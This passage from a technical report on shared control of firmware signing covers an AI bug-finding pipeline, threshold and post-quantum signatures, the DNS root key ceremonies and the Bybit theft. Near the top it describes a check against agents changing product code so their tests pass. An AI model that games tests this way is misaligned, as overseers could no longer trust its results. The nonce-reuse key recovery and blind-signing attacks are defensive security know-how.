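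One agent first summarises the project's design, including deliberate precautions that might look like mistakes. Other agents then audit the files one by one and report possible flaws. Another agent merges duplicate reports, and a sceptical reviewer rejects any report that the code does not support. For each remaining report, an agent tries to demonstrate the flaw with a test in the project's test system. An automatic check looks for signs that the agent changed the product's code to make its test succeed.

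The researchers ran Mjolnir on six codebases totaling 344 files and about 72,000 lines. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs.

| Code | Scans | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's main runtime firmware | 9, with three AI models | 37 |
| Caliptra's control-processor firmware | 1 | 9 |
| Caliptra's device-identity code | 1 | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first updatable boot stage | 1 | 3 |
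| OpenTitan's hardware design | 1 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT's services | 1 | 10 |

The number of distinct bugs is probably lower than 64, because the 37 findings in the runtime firmware include repeats from different scans. The study also defines bugs broadly, counting missing precautions that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. Maintainers disagreed about these. On the 56 runtime findings that more than one maintainer judged, they agreed only 51% of the time, and the researchers settled the disputes. For the most thoroughly tested model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, all 24 remaining findings turned out to be real, 6 of them after such a dispute.

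Mjolnir also misses many bugs. In a test on 34 bugs that Caliptra's developers had fixed after the two AI models' training data ended, it found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 7 and 12 for the best simple agent using the same model. With Flash, the auditing agents found 18, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed 8 of them. Repeated scans help, since 16 of the 25 distinct issues found in five Flash scans appeared in only one scan. So a clean result, such as the one for Caliptra's device-identity code, is weak evidence that the code is safe.

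The researchers are withholding details of the new bugs until the projects have fixed them, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of the bugs would let a chip run firmware without both signatures. Four of the five researchers did the work while at Google, one of Caliptra's founders, so the study was not a fully independent audit.

Most of the confirmed findings are in firmware that vendors can update. But on a chip with a locked owner key, a fix to Caliptra's firmware also needs the owner's signature. Flaws in a boot ROM or the hardware remain in every chip already made.

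Outsiders, including attackers, can search open source code this way, and Mjolnir itself is public. Three projects now run it on proposed changes before accepting them, and it checked more than 800 changes in four months. Nvidia can search its own GPU firmware this way, but its customers cannot because they do not have the source code.

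## Splitting one signing key: threshold signatures and the post-quantum problem

Caliptra's boot ROM checks separate signatures from the vendor and the owner. Threshold signing instead splits one key among several holders, so it also works for chips whose boot ROM can check only one signature. The method is well developed for elliptic-curve signatures but much less so for signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

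### Dividing a key into shares

The usual way to split a key is Shamir secret sharing, which hides the key in a polynomial. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the polynomial is a straight line. In a toy example, the signing key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, so the line is *f*(*z*) = 7 + 3*z*. The key is *f*(0), which no holder receives. Holder 1 gets *f*(1) = 10, holder 2 gets *f*(2) = 13, which reduces to 2, and holder 3 gets *f*(3) = 16, which reduces to 5.

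Two points determine a line, so any two holders could work out the key. One share is useless by itself. Holder 1 knows that the line has the value 10 at *z* = 1, but exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 10, so all eleven keys remain equally likely. A *k*-of-*n* scheme works the same way with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine.

The participating holders recover the key, *f*(0), by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 11. The weight of holder *i* is the product of *j* / (*j* − *i*) over every other participant *j*. If holders 1 and 3 take part, their weights are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so the weights become 7 and 5. The weighted shares add up to 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11.

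### Signing without assembling the key

Anyone who computed that sum would know the key and could sign alone from then on. Schnorr signatures, a simple kind of elliptic-curve signature, make the sum unnecessary. An ordinary Schnorr signer with key *x* picks a secret one-time number *r*, called a nonce, and publishes a commitment *R* computed from it. She hashes *R*, her public key and the message to get a challenge *c*, then computes *s* = *r* + *c* · *x*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *s*). Because the formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers, several holders can each compute a part of *s* and add the parts together.

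Suppose holders 1 and 3 pick the nonces 4 and 9, and the challenge is 2.

1. Holder 1 computes 4 + 2 × 7 × 10 = 144, which leaves 1.
2. Holder 3 computes 9 + 2 × 5 × 5 = 59, which leaves 4.
3. The parts add up to *s* = 5.

The combined nonce is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 2 when divided by 11. A single signer with that nonce and the whole key would get 2 + 2 × 7 = 16, which also leaves 5.

The device has to check the signature without knowing the key. In the toy example, it can use powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. All the results below are reduced modulo 23. The public key is 2^7, which is 13. The holders publish 2^4 and 2^9, which are 16 and 6, and multiplying these gives *R* = 4. The device then checks that 2^5 equals *R* × 13^2. Both are 9, so the signature passes. The check is the same no matter how many people made the signature.

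The toy example omits most of what makes the scheme secure. It has only eleven possible keys, so anyone could try them all, whereas the common Ed25519 signature scheme has about 2^252. The challenge should come from a hash, but here it is a convenient number. The example also assumes that someone honest dealt the shares and that both holders chose their nonces properly.

### FROST

FROST is a threshold version of Schnorr signatures that deals with these problems. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. The RFC represents the consensus of a cryptography research group but is not an official internet standard.

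The specification leaves key generation open. One option is a trusted dealer who creates the key, hands out the shares and must be trusted to delete the key afterward. The other is joint key generation, in which the whole key never exists anywhere. In the toy example, each holder would choose a random line, for instance 2 + 5*z*, 9 + *z* and 7 + 8*z*. Each would privately send every other holder the value of their line at that holder's number. Holder 1 would then have 7, 10 and 4, which add up to 21, or 10 modulo 11, the same share as before. The three lines add up to 7 + 3*z* modulo 11, but nobody has seen all three. A real protocol also needs a way to catch a holder who sends values that don't lie on one line.

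Signing takes two rounds. A coordinator, who may be anyone, passes the messages around:

1. Each participant creates two secret nonces and sends the coordinator the matching public commitments.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each participant checks the list, computes a part of the signature and returns it.

The coordinator then adds up the parts and should verify the result before publishing it.

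The second nonce protects against a forgery that worked on earlier threshold Schnorr schemes. A dishonest participant could open many signing sessions at once, choose their own commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine the answers from those sessions into a signature on a message nobody had approved. In FROST, each participant multiplies the second nonce by a hash of the message, the group's public key, all the commitments and the participant's own number. As a result, a participant's part of a signature from one session is useless in any other.

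Holders must also keep their nonces secret and never reuse them. Suppose holder 1 reused the nonce 4 when the challenge was 3. The new part would be 4 + 3 × 7 × 10 = 214, which is 5 modulo 11. Anyone who saw both parts could subtract the old from the new and get 4, which must equal holder 1's weight times their share. Dividing 4 by the weight, 7, modulo 11 gives the share, 10. Connolly and colleagues therefore require participants to delete each nonce after use, and to create new ones by hashing 32 fresh random bytes with their share. A holder who restores a signing computer from a backup between the two rounds could break this rule by accident.

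Ordinary Ed25519 signers avoid the problem by computing the nonce from the message, so different messages get different nonces. Doing this in a group would be disastrous, because a dishonest participant could ask the group to sign the same message twice and change only their own nonce. The challenge would then change while the honest participants' nonces stayed the same.

The coordinator learns no secrets. An attacker who controls the coordinator and *k* − 1 holders still cannot forge a signature but can block one, because every participant chosen for a session has to complete it honestly. The coordinator can check each part separately, find out who sent a bad one, and start again with someone else. Holders who don't answer are harder to deal with, because FROST provides no way to tell a refusal from a broken connection.

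FROST doesn't prevent blind signing, so Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message instead of signing whatever the coordinator sends.

### How much a quorum helps

Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their share to a thief over some period. The thief needs at least *k* shares, so for 3-of-5 the probability is 10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5, or about 0.12%. Now suppose each holder is unavailable 5% of the time. The group cannot sign when at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders are unavailable.

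| Rule | A thief can sign | The group cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Moving from one key to 3-of-5 reduces both risks by a factor of about 43. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 makes theft thousands of times less likely still, but the group then fails to sign almost a quarter of the time. That may be tolerable if the missing holder is only on holiday, because most firmware releases can wait a week. It is much worse if a holder has lost their share for good, since a 5-of-5 group could then never sign again.

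The figures also apply to multisignatures. They are optimistic, because real holders often share software, suppliers or habits, so one mistake can affect several of them at once.

### What existing chips can accept

A threshold signature needs no change to the boot ROM if it has exactly the format the ROM expects. Two of FROST's settings, for Ed25519 and Ed448, produce signatures that existing verifiers accept. Its setting for the widely used P-256 curve produces Schnorr signatures, which a chip that checks ECDSA signatures on that curve would reject. Such a chip needs threshold ECDSA, which exists but is more complicated because the ECDSA formula multiplies secret numbers together, so the key holders cannot just add up their parts.

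Chips that have already left the factory have the hash of the vendor's existing public key in their fuses, and a jointly generated key would not match it. The vendor could divide the key it already has, but it might keep a whole copy. It could instead use the old root key to certify a jointly generated key for everyday signing, but whoever had the root key could later certify a different one. A group that doesn't trust the vendor therefore has to start with new chips, although these can use the old ROM design with a new hash in the fuses.

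A multisignature needs a ROM that counts signatures, but it would let investigators identify who approved a harmful update from the file itself. A finished FROST signature doesn't contain that information. The participants know who else took part because they all receive the list of commitments, but investigators would have to rely on the group's own records.

The two approaches also differ in how the group replaces a member. With a multisignature, the device needs a new public key, which is impossible if the list is in fuses with no spare slots. Threshold holders can change their shares and keep the same public key. In the toy example, they would add a random line that is zero at *z* = 0, such as 4*z*. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, and the key is still 7. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would compute 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11, the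 wrong key.

This is useful for a chip that may run for ten years on one fused key. However, the holders could hand the key to a different group in the same way, and neither the chip nor its owner would detect the change. Former holders also have to delete their old shares, because any two old shares from the toy example still give 7.

### Why hash-based signatures are hard to share

FROST offers no protection against a quantum computer, however many people hold shares. The replacements NIST has standardised include LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA, which rely only on hash functions, and ML-DSA, which relies on algebraic problems involving lattices.

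The simplest hash-based scheme signs a single bit, once. The signer picks two random secrets, *s*0 and *s*1, and publishes the hash of each. She then reveals *s*0 to sign a 0 or *s*1 to sign a 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secret and comparing the result with the published hash. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA are elaborate versions of this idea. In practice, signers save space by deriving their many secrets from one short seed with a hash function.

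The seed is hard to share because it has to be hashed, and hash functions are designed to destroy the additive relationship that lets holders combine their parts of a Schnorr signature. If two holders have shares that add up to the seed, the hashes of their shares have no useful relation to the hash of the seed. Either somebody reassembles the seed to hash it, and can then sign alone, or the holders compute the hash jointly without revealing their shares to each other. This joint method, called secure multi-party computation, is slow because the parties have to process the hash function one logical operation at a time.

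Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas (2026), in *Threshold Signing for Standard Hash-Based Signatures is Expensive*, prove a version of this obstacle. They consider protocols in which each party uses the hash function only by putting in a value it knows and reading the result. They show that no such protocol can be secure if all parties but one may be dishonest, there is no trusted dealer, and nobody has prepared shared data in advance. In their proof, the dishonest parties follow the protocol until the group has made one signature, and record every value they hashed. They can then use those values to forge another signature, because the security of a hash-based signature depends entirely on keeping them secret. The dishonest parties don't know what the honest party hashed, but they can fill in random guesses and still succeed often enough to break the scheme.

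The general form of this argument applies only to groups with thousands of members, so it would be irrelevant to firmware. For SLH-DSA, which is based on the SPHINCS+ scheme, Kondi and colleagues have a simpler argument that applies to as few as two parties. At least one of the hashes takes as input a secret that nobody may learn, usually the key from which the other keys are derived. In a protocol of this kind, some party has to supply that input and would therefore know the secret.

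Threshold signing is still possible if the parties compute the hashes jointly. *Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions* (Branco and Malavolta, 2025) showed that functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse are enough to build threshold signatures for any *k* and *n*, as long as the protocol uses the function's internal workings. However, joint hashing is slow. In a two-party test with unoptimised code, Kondi and colleagues needed about 0.32 seconds for one hash chain in an XMSS signature. Each signature uses 67 chains, which would take about 21 seconds in sequence. For SPHINCS+, they estimate more than a million hashes and over 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), though they expect better methods to reduce this considerably.

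In the abstract of the same talk, which NIST lists as *Black-Box Threshold Signing of Hash-Based Signatures is Impossible*, the three researchers argue against adopting SLH-DSA wherever people may need threshold signing. That is good advice for a website that signs thousands of times a second, but it is less convincing for firmware, because a chipmaker that releases a few versions a year could let the computers run overnight. More holders and stronger protection against cheating would make signing even slower.

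### Sharing LMS keys with a dealer

The proof does not rule out a trusted dealer, and *Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) uses one to split LMS and XMSS keys among several holders. Each one-time key in an LMS key is in effect a large table of secret values. To sign, the signer reveals one value from each row, chosen by the hash of the message. The dealer calculates all the tables in advance and divides every value into shares, so the holders never have to hash a secret together. They only release their shares of the values that the hash selects.

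The dealer gives each holder one short key that generates their shares, so the holders don't have to store huge tables. The dealer also puts the data needed to correct the results into a file of roughly 0.1 to 10 gigabytes, which need not be secret. Signing takes two exchanges with an aggregator, who does the same job as FROST's coordinator. In the first, the holders jointly reveal a random number that goes into the hash of the message, and check that it is the one the dealer intended. In the second, they release their shares of the signature. The result is a standard LMS signature, so a chip that accepts LMS needs no change.

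Kelsey and colleagues give each possible group of signers its own supply of one-time keys, so that the holders don't use the same key twice. A 3-of-5 scheme has 10 possible groups, so an LMS key with 32,768 one-time keys would give each group about 3,277 signatures, far more than any chipmaker needs. A 10-of-20 scheme has 184,756 groups, so even a key with a million one-time keys would give each group only five signatures. Kelsey and colleagues consider 3-of-5 very practical, 5-of-9 workable and 10-of-20 impractical. Applying the method to SLH-DSA would generally take too much set-up time and storage.

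Fixed groups have some advantages. A single LMS signer might reuse a one-time key after one computer fault, but in a 3-of-5 scheme three devices would have to make the same mistake. The dealer can also choose which groups may sign. For an AI chip, it could let the vendor sign with any one of three outside organisations, and reserve a small supply of signatures for those three to use together if the vendor closes down. But if one of five holders permanently loses their device, the six of the ten groups that include them can no longer sign, and 60% of the signatures are lost.

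The main weakness is the dealer, who knows the whole key and could keep a copy. Since the dealer acts only once, the holders could meet to watch a new computer act as the dealer and then destroy it, but they would still have to trust its software. Muñoz, Agudo and colleagues (2026), in *Dealing Haystack*, tried to reduce this trust. In their lighter version, the dealer can still forge signatures but can no longer impersonate a holder during signing. They also describe a set-up without a dealer, in which the holders generate everything by secure multi-party computation. They implemented the signing protocol in Java and found that it performs about as well as other post-quantum threshold schemes.

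### Sharing ML-DSA keys

ML-DSA looks more like Schnorr. The signer picks a random list of numbers *y*, derives a challenge *c* from it and the message, and answers with *z* = *y* + *c* · *s*, where *s* is part of the secret key. So the holders can again add up their parts. But the numbers in *z* have to stay within certain limits, or the signatures would gradually reveal the key. A signer who gets a number outside the limits discards the attempt and starts again. A group has to make that decision about its combined answer, and sharing rejected attempts within the group could leak information about the key. The standard also involves rounding and hashing, which don't split into parts that add up.

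Researchers have found several ways around this. In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first threshold scheme fully compatible with ML-DSA, for a small number of parties. In *A Full Threshold NIST PQC-Compliant Framework for Distributed Trust*, Sedghighadikolaei, Sun and colleagues compare three other schemes. One supports two parties, one up to six and one any number. They note that all three produce valid ML-DSA signatures, but none follows the official signing procedure exactly. One, for example, chooses the random numbers independently of the message.

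A boot ROM checks only the finished signature, so it would accept all of these. US government agencies, though, have to use approved procedures and might need a new security review for a modified one. Sedghighadikolaei and colleagues therefore designed SHIELD, which carries out the official procedure step by step under secure multi-party computation. Four servers can sign in under half a second even over a slow network. But SHIELD needs a trusted authority to generate the key and divide it, and every server has to take part in every signature. With the 5% figure from above, four servers would fail to sign about 19% of the time, and losing one server's share would make signing permanently impossible.

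### The NIST call and the US deadlines

The US has no official standard for any of these threshold schemes yet. NIST issued its call for them in January 2026, covering threshold versions of algorithms it has already standardised and of some it has not. A threshold signature for a standardised algorithm must pass the ordinary verification procedure, and its designers must prove it secure against participants who actively cheat.

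Teams first present a preview and later submit a full package with a specification, working code and measurements. After the third round of previews, in October 2026, NIST listed 60 entries, including FROST, Haystack and three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS). In January, NIST planned to collect the packages in October (*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, 2026), but it later postponed setting the deadlines until after the third round. Public analysis will begin after the packages are submitted. NIST plans to report on the submissions, possibly with recommendations for future work, but has not promised to choose a winner. A chipmaker that wants an officially approved threshold scheme could wait years.

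The US government is pushing its agencies and suppliers towards post-quantum signatures. Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 sets deadlines for federal agencies to switch and orders the development of requirements for certain contractors, according to *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026). NIST also plans to stop allowing algorithms that a quantum computer could break sometime in the 2030s, according to *PQ Signatures* (Kondi, Lapiha and Prakash, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells threshold signing. Chip makers need to start early, because an accelerator sold in 2027 that checks only elliptic-curve signatures will still check only those in 2035.

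### Choosing between the designs

Porechna compares the ways of sharing control by three properties, which translate easily to chips:

- **Native-signature compatibility:** the result is one ordinary signature that an unchanged verifier accepts.
- **Unilateral-signing resistance:** at no point, including set-up, can one party, dealer or device sign alone.
- **Threshold-layer agility:** the group can switch to another signature algorithm without rebuilding its system of shared approval.

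| Design | Works with an unchanged ROM | Nobody can sign alone | Easy to change algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold signature, such as FROST | Yes | Yes, if the holders generate the key jointly | No |
| Secure multi-party computation of the normal signing procedure | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Shared hash-based key, such as Haystack | Yes | Depends on the set-up | No |
| Multisignature | No | Yes | Yes |
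| HSM that signs after *k* approvals | Yes | No | Yes |

No design in the survey has all three properties. A threshold signature has the first two, but it builds the signature formula into the group's shares and procedures, so changing the formula requires new shares and procedures. With a multisignature, each member needs only a new ordinary key, but the device has to count the signatures. An HSM allows the old ROM and approval process to stay, but it holds the whole key in one box.

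Porechna wrote the study, a preprint, at the company EternaX Labs, mainly with the custody of digital money in mind. She calls the pattern a tension between designs and explicitly does not claim to have proved that the three properties are incompatible. She also invented one of the designs she classifies, a "dual gate" that combines ordinary signatures with a separate shared secret, and she gives it the same marks as a multisignature. Her definition of the third property is strict, and someone willing to replace the key shares as long as the software stays the same could reasonably give the second row a "yes".

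Nobody can change the ROM in chips already in use, so their makers must choose between a threshold signature and an HSM. Only the threshold signature can prevent one party from signing alone. For new chips, a ROM that checks only elliptic-curve signatures has to change for the post-quantum transition anyway, and designers could also make it count several signatures. Each party could then sign with an ordinary ML-DSA key, without waiting for NIST to assess a threshold version. Three such signatures in Caliptra's format would take up about 14 kilobytes, a small fraction of a typical firmware file.

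## Quorums in practice: the DNS root key and the Bybit theft

Splitting control of a key helps only if enough holders can take part when a signature is needed and they know what they are signing. Two quorums outside the chip industry have had trouble meeting these conditions. Several people are needed to unlock the DNS root key, the most important key in the internet's naming system, and the COVID-19 pandemic kept them all at home in 2020. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 after its signers approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented.

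### What the DNS root key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so a resolver (a server that looks up names for users) can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain, like the one in secure boot. Signatures from the root of the system authenticate the keys of .org, and signatures from .org authenticate the keys of example.org. Resolvers start checking the chain from a public key they already have, called the trust anchor.

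Two organisations divide the signing at the root. The US company Verisign signs the root's data with a working key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, runs the naming functions known as IANA and operates the root key, whose public half is the trust anchor. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows only one real use of the root key, signing the short list of public keys in service at the root. A chipmaker's root key does the same job when it certifies lesser keys.

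### How a signing ceremony works

IANA usually holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has its own team of seven volunteers called crypto officers, according to Filip (2023), in *Root Zone KSK ceremony*. At least three must take part, and none may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the public keys for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
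2. Staff open the safes that contain the HSM and the officers' smart cards. Each card is in a deposit box with two locks. The officer has one key and a staff member has the other, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024).
3. Three officers' cards go into the HSM, one at a time, to activate it. The officers have to stay for as long as it is active.
4. The participants compare the hash of Verisign's file with the hash they expect, and the HSM signs the lists of keys.
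5. IANA sends the signatures to Verisign and shuts the HSM down.

Staff follow a published script, and anyone can watch the live stream or the recording. Outside auditors and Verisign staff attend. The staff member who runs the ceremony may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness.

No signature may be valid for more than 21 days, so each ceremony produces a series of them to cover three months.

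### Three officers, one complete key

The HSM contains the complete root key, and the officers' cards only unlock it. Signing therefore requires approval from several people but does not use a threshold signature. A resolver receives one ordinary RSA signature, which would look the same if one person had activated the HSM alone.

IANA uses secret sharing only for the backups. When it generates a root key, it makes encrypted copies for both sites and divides the key that protects those copies among seven other volunteers, any five of whom can restore it. The volunteers must prove every year that they still have their shares. If three lost their shares, the other four could not restore the key to the backups, although the HSMs in service would still work.

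The policy also requires everything needed to activate the HSMs to stay at the site. An officer takes home only the key to a deposit box, and the PIN is the same for every smart card and appears in the policy document. A group of staff willing to break the rules could therefore drill open three boxes and use the root key without any officer, though they would have to get past cameras, sealed bags and colleagues who control other locks. The officers make it hard for staff to use the key secretly, but they cannot stop the organisation as a whole from using it.

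They would be similarly weak against a government order. Both sites and PTI are in the United States. An officer from another country could refuse to attend, but a court could order PTI to open the officer's box.

PTI and ICANN also control who takes part. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), a committee of their representatives approves all critical decisions about the root key, and IANA's staff maintain the list of officers. The outside volunteers therefore contribute mainly to the fourth question, who would notice. Someone who misused the key would probably need help from several insiders and would risk being exposed by the volunteers.

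### A broken lock and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found they could not open one of the safes. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, PTI's president, Davies (2020), mentioned moving the ceremony to the complete replica facility in Virginia. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault did not threaten the safe's contents. A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). Davies (2020) reported that by 15 February the safe was open and a new lock was going in, and the ceremony started about three days late.

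The delay caused no outage because the ceremony was to produce signatures that Verisign would not need until April, about six weeks later. This lead time helped at least as much as the second site did. A firmware quorum cannot sign that far ahead, because a security fix can't be written until someone finds the flaw.

The pandemic was a bigger problem. The next ceremony was due on 23 April, and ICANN had deliberately chosen officers from around the world to reduce risk, as its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains. This made it less likely that one disaster or one government would affect all of them, but it also meant that travel restrictions could keep nearly everyone away at once.

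In March, IANA put several options to the DNS community. One was to use three officers' cards in their absence, either by asking for their box keys in advance or by drilling the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied on the mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system of community representatives, but IANA chose a version of this option. Davies (2020), in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, announced that the ceremony would take place in El Segundo instead of Virginia, with minimum personnel. Four representatives handed over their box keys, and staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

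Myasoedov had a point, since the people in the room all worked for ICANN or PTI. But the absent officers had agreed to the change by sending their keys, which is much better than having staff drill open the boxes. The public also knew about the change beforehand.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the April ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three, as did the next one, in February 2021. IANA had to store most of them because its policy forbids releasing signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. The policy's change log dates the rules for these extra signatures to 7 April 2020, sixteen days before the April ceremony.

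IANA (2026) has since reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period to November 2025, and this run includes 2020. Such an audit checks whether an organisation followed its controls, so it provides little protection if the organisation can change those controls when they become inconvenient. IANA had good reasons to change its controls in 2020, but customers of a chipmaker would want to know who could change its signing rules and how much notice they would get.

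### IANA's emergency rules

IANA has written procedures for worse emergencies. Most of those described below are in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), and the deadlines for a lost or stolen key are in IANA's rollover plan.

| Problem | What staff may do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Officers can't attend and signatures are about to expire | Film the event, drill the deposit boxes if necessary and sign | They must hold an extra ceremony once enough officers can attend |
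| Nobody can enter either site | Create a temporary root key in another HSM | Resolvers do not trust the new key yet |
| Someone steals the root key | Publish an interim key within 48 hours | A ceremony must produce an official replacement within 90 days |
| All copies of the root key stop working | Publish an interim key within 48 hours | Resolver operators probably have to install the new key by hand |

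The first procedure is a permanent way for staff to bypass the officers, but they can use it only on site and must record it. The others are weaker than they look, because IANA cannot make resolvers accept a new root key just by publishing it. The party that checks the signatures makes the final decision, as a chip would if it counted signatures itself.

If the root key disappeared, staff would discover the loss at a ceremony, when Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days. Creating an interim key could take two days, and IANA must give resolver operators at least 30 days' notice, which leaves one day to spare in the worst case.

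### Replacing the root key in 2026

Planned replacement is much slower. IANA generated a new root key in April 2023, but then switched to a different HSM model and generated another key, KSK-2024, a year later. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, also gives the pandemic as a reason for the delay.

IANA published the new key on 11 January 2025. Most resolvers can add it automatically because it is signed with the old key, but they trust it only after seeing it for 30 days. Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send data on which keys they trust had adopted the new one.

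The root switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of problems on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. IANA is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and has scheduled a ceremony in April to delete it.

IANA needed 21 months from publishing the new key to using it, plus the time to generate the key and move it between sites. Resolvers can store a new trust anchor in ordinary memory, but an AI chip with one key hash in its fuses could not change keys at all. Chips that could change keys would still require a plan for machines that were switched off for the whole period.

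### What Bybit's signers approved

Bybit kept much of its cryptocurrency in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which counted the signatures itself. This was a true multisignature, and in that respect stronger than the arrangement for the DNS root key.

On 21 February 2025, three signers used a website run by Safe, the company behind the wallet software, to approve what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Two security firms hired by Bybit, Sygnia and Verichains, both traced the theft to malicious code on Safe's website. Attackers had got in through a Safe developer's computer and added the code two days earlier. It stayed inactive for other customers.

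The code showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices, which did not display it in a form they could easily understand. The signatures were valid, so the wallet contract accepted them.

The transaction made the wallet run the attackers' code, which replaced the program containing the wallet's rules with one the attackers had written. This moved no money itself, but it let the attackers empty the wallet without further signatures. They took about 400,000 ether and some related tokens, and within minutes removed the malicious code from the website. On 26 February the FBI blamed North Korea and put the loss at about $1.5 billion.

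The equivalent for a chip would be a bootloader update disguised as a bug fix. Once the holders of the signing keys approved it, the new bootloader would accept later firmware without their approval.

The thieves did not need to steal any signing keys. Requiring five signatures would not have stopped them if all five signers had relied on the same website. Stopping the theft would have required a signer to decode the transaction with different software on a different computer and refuse to sign.

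Even that might not have been enough in a larger group. In a 3-of-5 quorum, one careful signer who refuses cannot block a transaction if three of the other four approve it. The group needs a rule that everyone stops when anyone finds a mismatch, and a way to warn each other without relying on the same website.

### How shared causes defeat a quorum

The earlier estimate that thieves would defeat a 3-of-5 quorum only 0.12% of the time assumed that each holder had a separate 5% risk. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that compromises every holder at once, such as malicious code in a program they all use. The combined risk is

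0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 = 0.011, or about 1.1%.

This is more than nine times the original figure, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared event. Requiring all five signatures would reduce the risk only to 1.0%. Cutting the chance of the shared event from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to about 0.2% without requiring more signatures.

It also matters how many holders share the weakness:

| Holders that the 1% event compromises | Chance that a thief can sign, 3 of 5 |
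|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| One | 0.13% |
| Two | 0.26% |
| Three or more | 1.1% |

A thief needs three shares, so compromising two holders still leaves one to get some other way. A group that requires *k* signatures should therefore try to ensure that fewer than *k* of its members rely on the same product, supplier or employer. This is hard to achieve completely, since members may all use the same brand of signing device or the same web browser.

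Shared causes can also stop a group from signing. If each of seven DNS officers independently had a 5% chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three would be available about once in 166,000 ceremonies. This actually happened at the 41st ceremony, because a pandemic affected all the officers at once.

### What firmware signers need

A firmware quorum could easily repeat Bybit's mistake. The vendor would send each signer a large file and a description of the changes, and the signers would approve the file based on the description alone. To avoid blind signing, they need some tools that do not come from the vendor, a readable account of the change, a build they can reproduce, and time to review the change.

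Each signer should compute the file's hash on her own computer and compare it with the hash on the screen of her signing device. This catches a file that someone swapped just before signing. The signers should not all install the same hashing program from the vendor's website, because a compromised program could show all of them a false hash, just as the compromised wallet interface showed Bybit's signers a false transaction.

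The description of the change should explain how it affects control as well as which bugs it fixes. Signers need to know which chips will accept the update, whether it raises the minimum version, and whether it affects the bootloader or the list of keys. The signing device should read these facts from the signed manifest and display them in plain language.

A label in the manifest is only useful if the chip enforces it. The chip must prevent an update labeled "ordinary update" from changing the boot rules, whatever code it contains. Bybit's wallet had no such barrier, so the three signatures that could approve a transfer could also replace the wallet's whole program. If a chip required a fourth signature for rule changes, an attacker who deceived three signers about a bug fix would not gain permanent control of the chip.

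The signers also have to know that the file came from the source code they reviewed. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's network-management software while it was being built, and the company then signed the malicious version and sent it to thousands of customers.

Reproducible builds solve this part of the problem by letting signers compile the code themselves and compare the results. Compilers often include in their output the date, a folder name or the order in which a particular computer processed the files, and any of these can change the hash. The vendor must therefore fix these details in advance and tell signers exactly which compiler and settings to use. Signers should compare the files before anyone attaches a signature, since signatures would make identical builds look different.

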